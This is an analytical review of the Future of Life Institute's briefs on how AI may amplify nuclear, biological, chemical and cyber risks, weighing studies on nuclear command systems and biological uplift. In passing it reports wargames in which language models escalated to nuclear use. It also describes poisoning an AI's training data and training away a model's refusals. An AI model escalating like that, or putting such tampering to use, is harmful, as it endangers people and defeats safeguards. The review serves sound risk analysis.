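# The Future of Life Institute's "AI Convergence" work on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks

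## What is "AI Convergence", and where did it come from?

AI convergence is the Future of Life Institute's name for the way artificial intelligence can combine with another dangerous technology and make it more dangerous. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit advocacy group, and its project of that name covers nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber threats. FLI's *AI Convergence* page opens with the claim that AI is dual-use, and that this can "amplify" the same quality in other technologies. A dual-use technology is one that people can use for both good and harm. For example, software that searches for new medicines can also search for poisons. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) begins with a drug-discovery model that took six hours to suggest 40,000 possible weapons.

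The project page gathers three short briefs for US policymakers, all by Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein of FLI.

| Brief | Date |
|---|---|
| *Cybersecurity and AI* | 10 October 2023 |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* | 14 November 2023 |
| *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* | 27 February 2024 |

All three have the same subtitle, "Problem Analysis and US Policy Recommendations", and the same structure. Chaudhry and Klein define the domain, describe the problem that AI creates in it, and list what they want the US government to do.

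This work consists of three briefs and a page that ties them together, though people often mistake it for a single Future of Life Institute (FLI) report from 2023. The chemical and biological brief came out in 2024, and the page is dated 7 June 2024 in FLI's *Archives*, where its content type is "project". No earlier date for the page has turned up, nor has any document that merges the briefs. The dates matter when weighing the recommendations because President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, after the cybersecurity brief and before the other two.

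FLI is a campaigning organisation with firm views. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on building AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. FLI also says on its website that companies are developing frontier AI in "an unsafe and unaccountable manner". It makes grants as well, and Hamza Chaudhry leads both this work and its dealings with the federal government on AI and national security, according to his FLI biography. The briefs are therefore likely to dwell more on dangers than benefits. That is no reason to dismiss them, and much of FLI's early material on the subject comes from other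 institutions, where readers can check it.

### From a film about nuclear war to a general argument

The work began with nuclear weapons. On 17 July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released *Artificial Escalation*, a short fiction film by the production company Space Film & VFX. It is set in 2032, when the United States and China have both put AI throughout their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems used to warn, order and control nuclear forces. In the synopsis on FLI's page for the film, American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders discover during a disaster that their new operating system has sped everything up, leaving them little time to understand events and even less to stop them.

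The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine on nuclear and other man-made risks, published an opinion piece to accompany the film. *'Artificial Escalation'* appeared the day before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI, and it calls putting AI into NC3 "a terrible idea". It describes people willingly handing over control to AI under the illusion that they still have it, and rates this as more realistic than the usual stories about losing control of AI, in which a machine goes rogue or a villain misuses one.

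The same month, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a companion paper, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), an eight-page primer on existing work. FLI cautions in an opening note that, as a literature review, the paper does not reflect FLI's own policy positions. It relies most heavily on a 2020 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and a 2021 report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington.

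The primer borrows a scheme from SIPRI that sorts the risks into three layers. The first covers weaknesses of AI itself, such as unpredictable behaviour and exposure to cyberattack. The second covers the risks of using AI for any military purpose, such as faster fighting and the gradual loss of human control over force. The third covers risks specific to nuclear weapons, such as a state losing confidence in its ability to strike back after an attack. Flaws in the first layer carry over into the others, so an image classifier that an adversary can fool is much more dangerous in an early-warning centre than in a warehouse. FLI adds that geopolitics can worsen or ease all of these technical risks. The primer already contains most of the later convergence argument, but applies it only to nuclear weapons.

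The primer is also more balanced than the film. It includes a finding from NTI that the film leaves out: a few uses of AI in NC3, especially in communications, might make nuclear war less likely, while the effect of most uses was uncertain or harmful.

FLI extended its work beyond nuclear weapons in August 2023, when Emilia Javorsky and Hamza Chaudhry, both of FLI, published an article in the Bulletin on AI and "the new and old weapons of mass destruction". Two short summaries of the article make different claims. According to the Bulletin's own digest, which Salisbury CND (2023), a local branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, reposted on 21 August, AI's dual-use character makes it more likely that biological, chemical and nuclear technologies will also find both civilian and military uses. According to FLI's newsletter *'Imagine A World' is out today!*, the article examines how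 AI can "amplify and accelerate" risks from other technologies. A technology might spread to more military users without becoming more destructive, or become more destructive in the hands of the few states that already have it. The project page uses the word "amplify" for both, which is part of why the concept can seem unclear.

FLI did not invent the idea, and its page describes the phenomenon as one that "has come to be known as" AI convergence. Bajema (2018), in *WMD in the Digital Age*, had already examined how emerging technologies bear on weapons of mass destruction. The US military's National Defense University published that paper in a series called "Emergence & Convergence", and it opens with an imagined headline about terrorists releasing a biological weapon from a smartphone-controlled drone swarm. The United Nations University's undated *AI and Nuclear Weapons* uses the phrase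 "convergence of AI and nuclear weapons" and calls for more scrutiny of it. At NTI, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) published *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* in October 2023, the same month as FLI's first brief. So the term was in general use. FLI's contribution was to put four fields under one heading and take the result to policymakers in Washington.

### The argument

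The Future of Life Institute briefly explains its reasoning on the project page. It says policy specialists have traditionally studied each dangerous technology separately, assuming that the threats interact only a little. It argues that AI breaks that assumption, because people can build it into all the other technologies and make each of them riskier. It concludes that policymakers need to rethink the standard approach and need a typology of the ways risks converge.

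The best illustration of the claim that policy works in isolation comes from Chaudhry's background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). Chaudhry points out that biosecurity law deals with pathogens and physical materials, AI governance is still young, and the defence, health and homeland security departments have overlapping authority. The government could treat an AI model that can design DNA as a munition subject to export controls, a software product or a matter of public health, and it isn't obvious which agency should decide. The more than 50 experts at the roundtable behind the report also complained that responsibilities were scattered across agencies. FLI paid for the event, so this evidence comes from a sympathetic group, although congressional staff and officials of a national commission on biotechnology also attended.

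The complaint is stronger about legal authority than about thinking, since Bajema was studying combinations of technologies inside a military university five years before FLI's page existed. The habit of treating each weapon separately is also hard to break. FLI's own briefs each cover one domain, except that chemical and biological weapons share a brief. *Revolution or Evolution* (Zarka, 2026), a diplomats' guide to AI and weapons of mass destruction, also treats nuclear, biological and chemical weapons separately. There are decent reasons for this, since a uranium enrichment plant and a mail-order DNA company have little in common, and the people who regulate one know almost nothing about the other.

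FLI's typology has two headings, "convergence by technology" and "convergence by security environment", which the project page doesn't define. They seem to come from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, by a user called HTC whose profile links to a website in Chaudhry's name. HTC tentatively suggested "convergence by technology" and "convergence by risk environment", but wrote that the wording had issues and that it was hard to find a scheme that captured the distinction perfectly.

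Examples elsewhere on the page make the meaning of the two terms fairly clear. In convergence by technology, AI acts directly on the other technology, as when someone uses an AI system to design a new pathogen. In convergence by security environment, AI changes what states believe or fear about one another, which raises the danger from weapons even when AI has not altered the weapons or their launch procedures. For example, AI-generated disinformation could push a nuclear-armed state to escalate. The distinction is of some use in choosing a response. Controls on models or laboratory supplies might stop the pathogen, but they would not stop the disinformation, which calls for hotlines and diplomacy.

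Some of the risks on the page don't fit neatly into one category. For example, FLI worries that AI will improve surveillance enough to make hidden nuclear forces easier to find. In this case AI is built into a military technology, but the harm comes through the fears of the state whose missiles are no longer hidden. FLI doesn't sort its own examples, and the typology it asked for remained just two labels. A later FLI-funded project at the Federation of American Scientists produced a fuller scheme, which organises the risks by threat, vulnerability and consequences.

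### Is AI "uniquely" able to amplify other risks?

The usual measure of how much AI amplifies a danger is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with other resources such as a search engine. If a chatbot correctly answers a question about a toxin, but ten minutes of searching would have given the same answer, the uplift is close to zero, even if the transcript looks alarming. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* identifies uplift as the new worry, since people were discussing the dual-use nature of biotechnology long before AI.

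Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said AI could add to biological risk in two ways. General-purpose chatbots may make it easier for people with little training to cause harm, and specialised biological tools may extend what experts can do. Participants also stressed that both effects are hard to measure, because laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that written answers can't convey. Research is also slow, and one participant noted that studies shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

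On its project page, FLI calls AI "uniquely capable" of being integrated with other technologies and amplifying their risks. Taken literally, this is hard to defend, because ordinary computing got into every one of these fields first. Weapons designers simulated nuclear explosions on computers, biologists used them to read genomes, and cyberattacks can't exist without them. The United Nations University article points out that both superpowers were already interested in AI for their nuclear forces in the 1960s. The Stimson Center's *A Critical Juncture* lists additive manufacturing (3D printing) and quantum technology alongside AI among the enabling technologies that drive convergence. *Converging Risks*, from FLI's partner the Federation of American Scientists, uses a milder phrase for AI, "general-purpose capability", which would also fit computing or electricity.

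A narrower version of the claim holds up better. Earlier computers did calculations for people who already knew what to calculate, but a large language model can supply some of the knowledge itself, such as by explaining a method or finding the mistake in a failed attempt. The same model can do this for both a virologist and a hacker, so a company that improves it may raise the risk in several fields at once without having intended to work on any of them.

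How easily the capability spreads also matters. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model and modify it, including by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public. A centrifuge, by contrast, takes up space, needs spare parts, and has to cross a border to reach a new owner.

None of this applies equally to every system FLI has in mind. A program that classifies missile launches or predicts how a protein folds does a single job, like earlier specialised software. The argument about knowledge carrying over from field to field applies to general-purpose models, and FLI's page doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of system. But the case for closer coordination between agencies holds without the word "uniquely", because AI is entering several dangerous fields at the same time,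 and officials in one may have no reason to notice what is happening in another.

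## How does FLI say AI could make nuclear war more likely?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Chaudhry and Klein (2023) argue that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence in four ways. States could build it into their nuclear command systems (NC3), use it to find each other's hidden missiles, or use it to attack each other's command systems. Convincing AI-generated falsehoods could also mislead leaders in a crisis. In most of the cases they describe, people still decide whether to launch, but with worse information or less time.

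### AI inside nuclear command and control

Chaudhry and Klein see three dangers in putting AI into NC3. The AI's output may be wrong, because AI systems learn from examples and there have been only two nuclear attacks, both in 1945. It may also be impossible to check, because researchers can't fully explain how advanced systems reach their conclusions and a missile can arrive within minutes. And if several nuclear powers add AI to their NC3, their systems may start reacting to one another, which FLI calls artificial escalation.

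The argument about sparse data is stronger for advising a president than for early warning. No system can learn from past nuclear wars how to give that advice, but militaries have recorded many missile launches, which are what an early-warning system has to recognise. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, expects AI to help with early warning by combining sensor readings with data on earlier launches. He makes this case in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the record of a roundtable that FLI funded.

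So it matters which part of NC3 is under discussion. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists five functions that US doctrine assigns to nuclear command. Long judges the risk of adding AI to each.

| Function | Possible use of AI | Long's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Combining infrared, radar and intelligence data | Probably modest |
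| Planning | Sorting satellite images, planning bomber routes | Fairly low |
| Decision-making | Anything from a digital reference book to an AI adviser | Rises with each step, and extreme if AI decides alone |
| Force management | Predicting when parts will fail | Modest or negligible |
| Force direction | Restoring broken communications, reassigning targets during an attack | Low for communications, high for targets |

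By contrast, participants in an earlier FLI-funded workshop put planning among the riskier uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

Most public information about how AI is actually used in NC3 concerns the United States. The workshop's participants understood that AI was already used in parts of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes these systems as narrow tools that each do one job. Missile-warning systems use rule-based software to identify a launch and its path, then pass the result to people for validation. A newer tool called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Public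 reporting does not make clear whether generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, has any role in NC3.

Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3. This seems to contradict the other accounts, though much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based programs as AI. These programs follow instructions written by people, and militaries have used them for decades. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, integration is under way without the safeguards to manage it.

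Shanahan worries more about systems outside NC3. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, and the summary might shape an assessment that reaches the president. The president and advisers might not know that AI had been used. A ban on AI in NC3 wouldn't prevent this. Chaudhry and Klein mention this risk only in their recommendations.

### Why a person "in the loop" may not be enough

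Chaudhry and Klein doubt that the usual reassurance, that a human will always make the final decision, would help much. They write that studies suggest the people in charge would be unlikely to challenge an AI system that reported an enemy launch, even if it were wrong. They call this tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it "machine bias", though the more common term is "automation bias".

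An illustration with invented numbers shows why this could be so dangerous. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99% of attacks, and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098

An alarm is therefore real only about 1% of the time, even though the system catches nearly every attack. This is because real attacks are much rarer than false alarms, which happen only about once every 27 years. An officer who knows only that the system is "99% accurate" could easily believe that an alarm is almost certainly real.

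An independent check makes an alarm much more reliable. If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, an alarm from both on the same day is real about 99% of the time. This supports Chaudhry and Klein's concern about output that nobody can verify in time. It also suggests a problem with software that merges readings from several sensors into one result, since the officer may no longer see whether the sensors agreed.

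Teaching officers to distrust every alarm wouldn't work either. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be one in 1,000, a single alarm from the same system would be right about 91% of the time.

The best-known case of an officer overruling the machine happened on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, retells the story in an essay for the 2025 workshop and argues that people rarely conclude that the machine is wrong, though one famous case isn't enough to establish how rare this is.

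FLI's brief offers little evidence on this point. Chaudhry and Klein's footnote on machine bias cites a BBC News article. Aguirre's essay repeats their passage almost word for word, but says only that people "may prove unlikely" to object. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop referred to a considerable literature on people following machines despite obvious reasons not to, and wanted more research on how people react to different ways of presenting information. For example, the same event could appear as a green box reading "missile fueling identified" or a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Aguirre notes that people also sometimes ignore useful analysis because a machine produced it.

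Long counters that warning systems are already semi-automated and can give false alarms. Long thinks the added risk from AI is modest by comparison. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, likewise sees room for AI to improve how warning systems process, verify and present information.

In the illustration, if AI cut false alarms to a tenth of their former rate, an alarm would be real about 9% of the time instead of 1%. That is a big improvement, but about ten in eleven alarms would still be false, and officers might trust the new system far more than the old one. Long gives no error rates for either kind of system, so the size of any real gain is unknown.

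### Artificial escalation and the wargame experiments

Artificial escalation is a feedback loop. One state's AI system detects unusual troop movements and recommends a higher alert. The rival's system detects the alert and recommends a stronger response. The first system then treats that response as confirmation of the threat. Chaudhry and Klein argue that commanders would follow these recommendations because they would expect the other side to act at machine speed and would fear being too slow.

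Researchers have begun to test part of this idea by letting language models play both sides of a crisis. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Rivera and colleagues ran simulations with five models in 2024, and all of them escalated, though nuclear strikes were rare.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they intended to do. They then chose an action without seeing the opponent's choice. The action could differ from the announcement, and the options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

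At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) wrongly says that models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The figure is the share of games, and each game contained many decisions. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the simulation's random accidents turned a more limited nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

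Payne's results give some support to the feedback loop FLI describes. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, which included threats as well as strikes, and no model offered even a minimal concession. But the loop wasn't inevitable. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished their game in seven.

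Time pressure seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects.

The most recent experiment produced much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios as multiple-choice questions, varied the country and wording, and asked each version five times. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Every model chose actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Both experiments tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't be the only reason for the difference. The format may also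 matter, because a model answering a single question doesn't face an opponent who retaliates or have to escape a losing position.

The models' inconsistency may be more worrying for anyone who wants their advice. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of those prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), although Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

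Neither experiment shows what a government would do. Payne's models played leaders with assigned personalities, and in some scenarios were told that the opportunity might not come again. Neither study put the same scenarios to human experts, so it is hard to say whether people would have been more careful, though Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that found models significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Newer models have also overtaken those used in both experiments. The biggest gap is that no human received the models' advice and decided whether to follow it, and FLI's argument about human control depends on that step.

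### Finding hidden missiles

A nuclear-armed state deters attack partly by being able to retaliate after suffering one. This second-strike capability depends on some weapons surviving, so states put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers that are hard to find. Chaudhry and Klein argue that AI could make surveillance good enough to find them. A government that expected to lose its missiles might fire them first in a crisis, or build many more in advance. Chaudhry and Klein add that imagined advances in surveillance could have the same effect as real ones.

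Shanahan agrees and calls constant AI tracking of other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing". Some specialists at the 2025 workshop suspected that China is enlarging its arsenal because it worries that its forces might not survive. They thought American AI for analysing sensor data and images could threaten China's mobile missiles. But China might also use AI to track American sensors and hide its launchers better.

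Disarming a nuclear power would be extremely difficult. For example, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, would have less than a 1% chance of destroying them all. On average, five would survive. But the defending government might not feel safe with five if the attacker also had missile defences. Russia and China have long worried about this combination of a first strike and missile defences.

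The 2026 war between the United States and Iran provides some evidence about how well a military can find mobile weapons, though only conventional ones. According to AI Frontiers, both sides used AI for targeting, and American drones circled in search of hidden missiles and drones before Iran could fire them. Iran still launched thousands, so the search missed many weapons even against a much weaker opponent.

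The same surveillance can also reduce tensions. Shanahan notes that AI could help states monitor and verify arms control agreements, which would give them less reason to assume the worst of each other.

### Cyberattack and poisoned data

Chaudhry and Klein's third concern is that AI will help attackers break into nuclear systems. Attackers could exploit zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, or trick and blackmail people in the chain of command with convincing personal messages. If NC3 contains AI, they could also tamper with the data it learns from, which is called data poisoning. For instance, someone who slipped mislabelled radar tracks into the training data might teach a system to treat a certain flight path as harmless.

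Participants in the 2025 workshop still considered the risk of data poisoning high, partly because AI systems are hard to inspect. But data poisoning affects only systems that learn from data. The rule-based software that Mishra and Reiner describe in missile warning does not, though attackers could still hack it. Much of the American system is also too old to run modern AI, which protects it from data poisoning for now.

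Neither of the Federation of American Scientists' reports describes a real AI-enabled attack on nuclear command, so the evidence for this pathway comes largely from what hackers have done elsewhere. Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws, which the Federation lists among the lower-risk uses that the government should try first.

### Disinformation in a crisis

Chaudhry and Klein's last pathway starts with a fake video or recording that appears to show an enemy preparing to use nuclear weapons. With missiles only minutes away, leaders might not have time to check whether it is real, and might "default to a nuclear response".

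It is easy to believe that AI-generated fakes could fool leaders. AI Frontiers reports that leaders in the United States and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. The claim that a fake video could lead to a launch is much less convincing. American warning of a missile attack relies on infrared and radar data, and a video wouldn't produce a signal on either. Shanahan also points out that leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate in some scenarios, and only minutes if they plan to launch on warning of an attack.

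Disinformation probably matters more for how it changes what people believe before an alarm sounds. In the illustration above, a single alarm is real 1% of the time on an ordinary day and 91% of the time in a severe crisis. A fake speech that convinced officers they were in such a crisis would make them much more likely to believe a false alarm, even though an attack was no more likely than before.

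### Would leaders hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers, a commentary site, argues that the debate pays too much attention to machines launching weapons. It considers AI unfit for the job because AI is too easy to fool and has no nuclear wars to learn from. It also argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, don't want to give up the most important decision of their lives. None of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military concerned nuclear decisions.

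This argument applies better to films than to FLI's brief, which is mainly about what people see and believe before they decide. AI Frontiers expects leaders to trust their own judgement over a machine's, and that may be true of presidents. But a president hears about an attack only after the warning has passed through sensors, software and officers, and the officers may be less confident in their own judgement. AI Frontiers also accepts that AI is raising the risk of nuclear war by speeding up arms races, causing miscalculation and leaving less time to respond. It estimates that leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten.

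It is also too confident that no government would automate a launch. Long cites the Soviet Union's Perimetr, a semi-automated system that, once activated, could enable a launch without further orders from the leadership if certain conditions were met. It appealed to a regime that had no clear line of succession and didn't trust its own officers, and Long thinks AI could appeal to similar regimes today. Payne gives another reason a government might be tempted, citing an experiment in which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans have less control over whether to carry them out.

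Experts still disagree about AI's overall effect on the risk of nuclear war. Shanahan thinks the dangers of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits, while Long sees several uses that would lower risk. The more than 60 people at the 2026 roundtable did not reach a consensus. They worried most consistently about speed, and one panellist argued that slow human diplomacy helps to prevent escalation.

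Supporters of AI in NC3 hope it will give leaders more time by confirming or dismissing an alarm sooner. Participants in the 2025 workshop warned that it might instead encourage quicker decisions. They also noted other ways to gain time, some of which may be less risky than AI. For example, a state that gave up the option of launching on warning would probably gain far more time than faster software could provide.

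## How does FLI say AI could aid chemical, biological and cyber attacks?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so FLI's nuclear brief is mainly about how governments might behave. Its other two briefs are more about how many people could carry out an attack.

Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, say AI could cause harm through specialised software that designs toxic substances or pathogens, and through large language models that spread expertise. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable later discussed both routes. Sandbrink (2023) had already distinguished the two kinds of tool in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, reasoning that language models mostly make existing abilities available to more people.

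### Software that designs poisons and pathogens

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. Chaudhry and Klein worry that these tools, and similar ones for chemistry, will let small groups identify poisons quickly and make pathogens deadlier or more contagious. They also expect new poisons that aren't on any government watch list and have no known treatment.

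FLI's main evidence is an exercise by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference about how its drug-discovery software could be misused. The software, MegaSyn, invents molecules and normally gives them a lower score if it predicts that they will be toxic. For the exercise, the team made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the team's chosen threshold, according to the 2022 paper *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reproduced by Ekins. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity than any publicly known agent.

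The team did all of this on a computer. They identified the known weapons by comparing structures with public databases, but chose not to test any of the substances or narrow down the list, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. So nobody knows how many of the new molecules are as toxic as predicted, or how many a chemist could make. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told the magazine that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins thought that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up the development of a weapon.

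Chaudhry and Klein accurately describe the new molecules as "putatively toxic" in one place, but elsewhere they write that the software found "40,000 toxins" and that the exercise showed such systems "could generate thousands of novel chemical weapons". Those two claims go well beyond what the company did. A list of candidates is useful to an attacker only if someone can pick out the ones that work, make them and deliver them, and the company tested none of those steps in the exercise.

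The evidence for pathogens is also incomplete. Researchers have used the AI models Evo and Evo 2 to design whole genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the phages were viable. But according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in experiments. The paper points out that a dangerous pathogen would probably need several traits together, such as multiplying in people, spreading between them and evading their immune systems. A new genetic sequence doesn't guarantee any of these.

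Chaudhry and Klein's claim about access is better supported. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, which found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

The most alarming claim in the brief is that AI could help attackers aim biological weapons at particular ethnic groups, families or individuals, and so make genocide easier "at a potentially global scale". It also has the weakest support, since Chaudhry and Klein's only source is a commentary in National Review, an American political magazine. They cite no experiment or technical study, so the claim deserves little weight as it stands.

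The two routes may also merge. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of whether general-purpose AI agents can recreate a biological AI tool when its developers have published only some of the details. If agents become good at this, keeping a specialised tool private will offer less protection.

### What chatbots add to a search engine

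Chaudhry and Klein argue that people used to gain dangerous expertise through a doctorate or a laboratory job, and that universities and employers controlled access to both. They say a language model bypasses those controls. They add that it could help an attacker deceive suppliers, or hire temporary workers who each do one small task without knowing the whole plan.

As evidence, FLI cites a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The groups learned of four potential pandemic pathogens and received an outline of how scientists make them from synthetic DNA, along with suggestions for getting outside help.

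This was a worrying result in 2023, but the exercise couldn't measure how much the chatbots helped because no group worked without one. The students could also use search engines on their own devices and had already heard experts discuss biological risks. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative classroom exercise, "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They also write that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to reliably cause a pandemic. They thought the only one of the four pathogens certain to cause a pandemic was also out of reach for people without scientific training. Chaudhry and Klein call the exercise an experiment and list what the students obtained, but leave out these caveats.

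A study with a control group was available by then. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) described a trial at RAND, an American research organisation, that asked 15 teams of three to each plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person.

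Eight specialists then scored every plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores using a geometric mean, so that a plan had to do well on both:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. They judged that the models' troubling answers mostly matched what was already on the internet.

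RAND announced the result in a newsletter of 25 January 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, a month before FLI's brief came out. Chaudhry and Klein cite only an earlier RAND paper from the same project, to support a sentence about how people can exploit language models to get hazardous information. Leaving out the result makes their case look stronger than it was.

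But the RAND trial didn't show that the risk was zero. With only four teams in the control group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to AI. They also used models from the summer of 2023 and didn't measure how far those models were from being useful. Walsh (2024), in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on the limits of such studies, quotes the study's release as saying that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", but a trial with fifteen teams can't support a conclusion that strong. An OpenAI trial with 100 participants, summarised by Chan and colleagues, found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4.

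### Knowledge and hands-on skill

AI systems improved quickly after those trials. Chan and colleagues report that the best model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about solving laboratory problems. Virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the virologists.

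Results depended on the test, though. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model beat the average human score on virology troubleshooting, but none matched the median expert at fixing errors in common laboratory procedures. These tests also measure how well models answer questions, which is different from making anything.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much language models help people with little biology experience do biology tasks on a computer. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds, did coding tasks with either language models or only the internet. Overall, participants with language models were about four times as accurate as those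 with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did even better on their own, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them.

A hands-on study gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory over eight weeks in summer 2025. Earlier public studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer. The tasks represented the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a safe virus as a stand-in. Participants had no instructor or written procedures. Half had only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters.

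Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by more than two and a half, or anything in between. The group with AI got further on average. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Of those with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

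Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up by doing laboratory work, was only part of the explanation. They and colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one of the tasks, which involved joining pieces of DNA.

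| Stage of the task | Participants with AI |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
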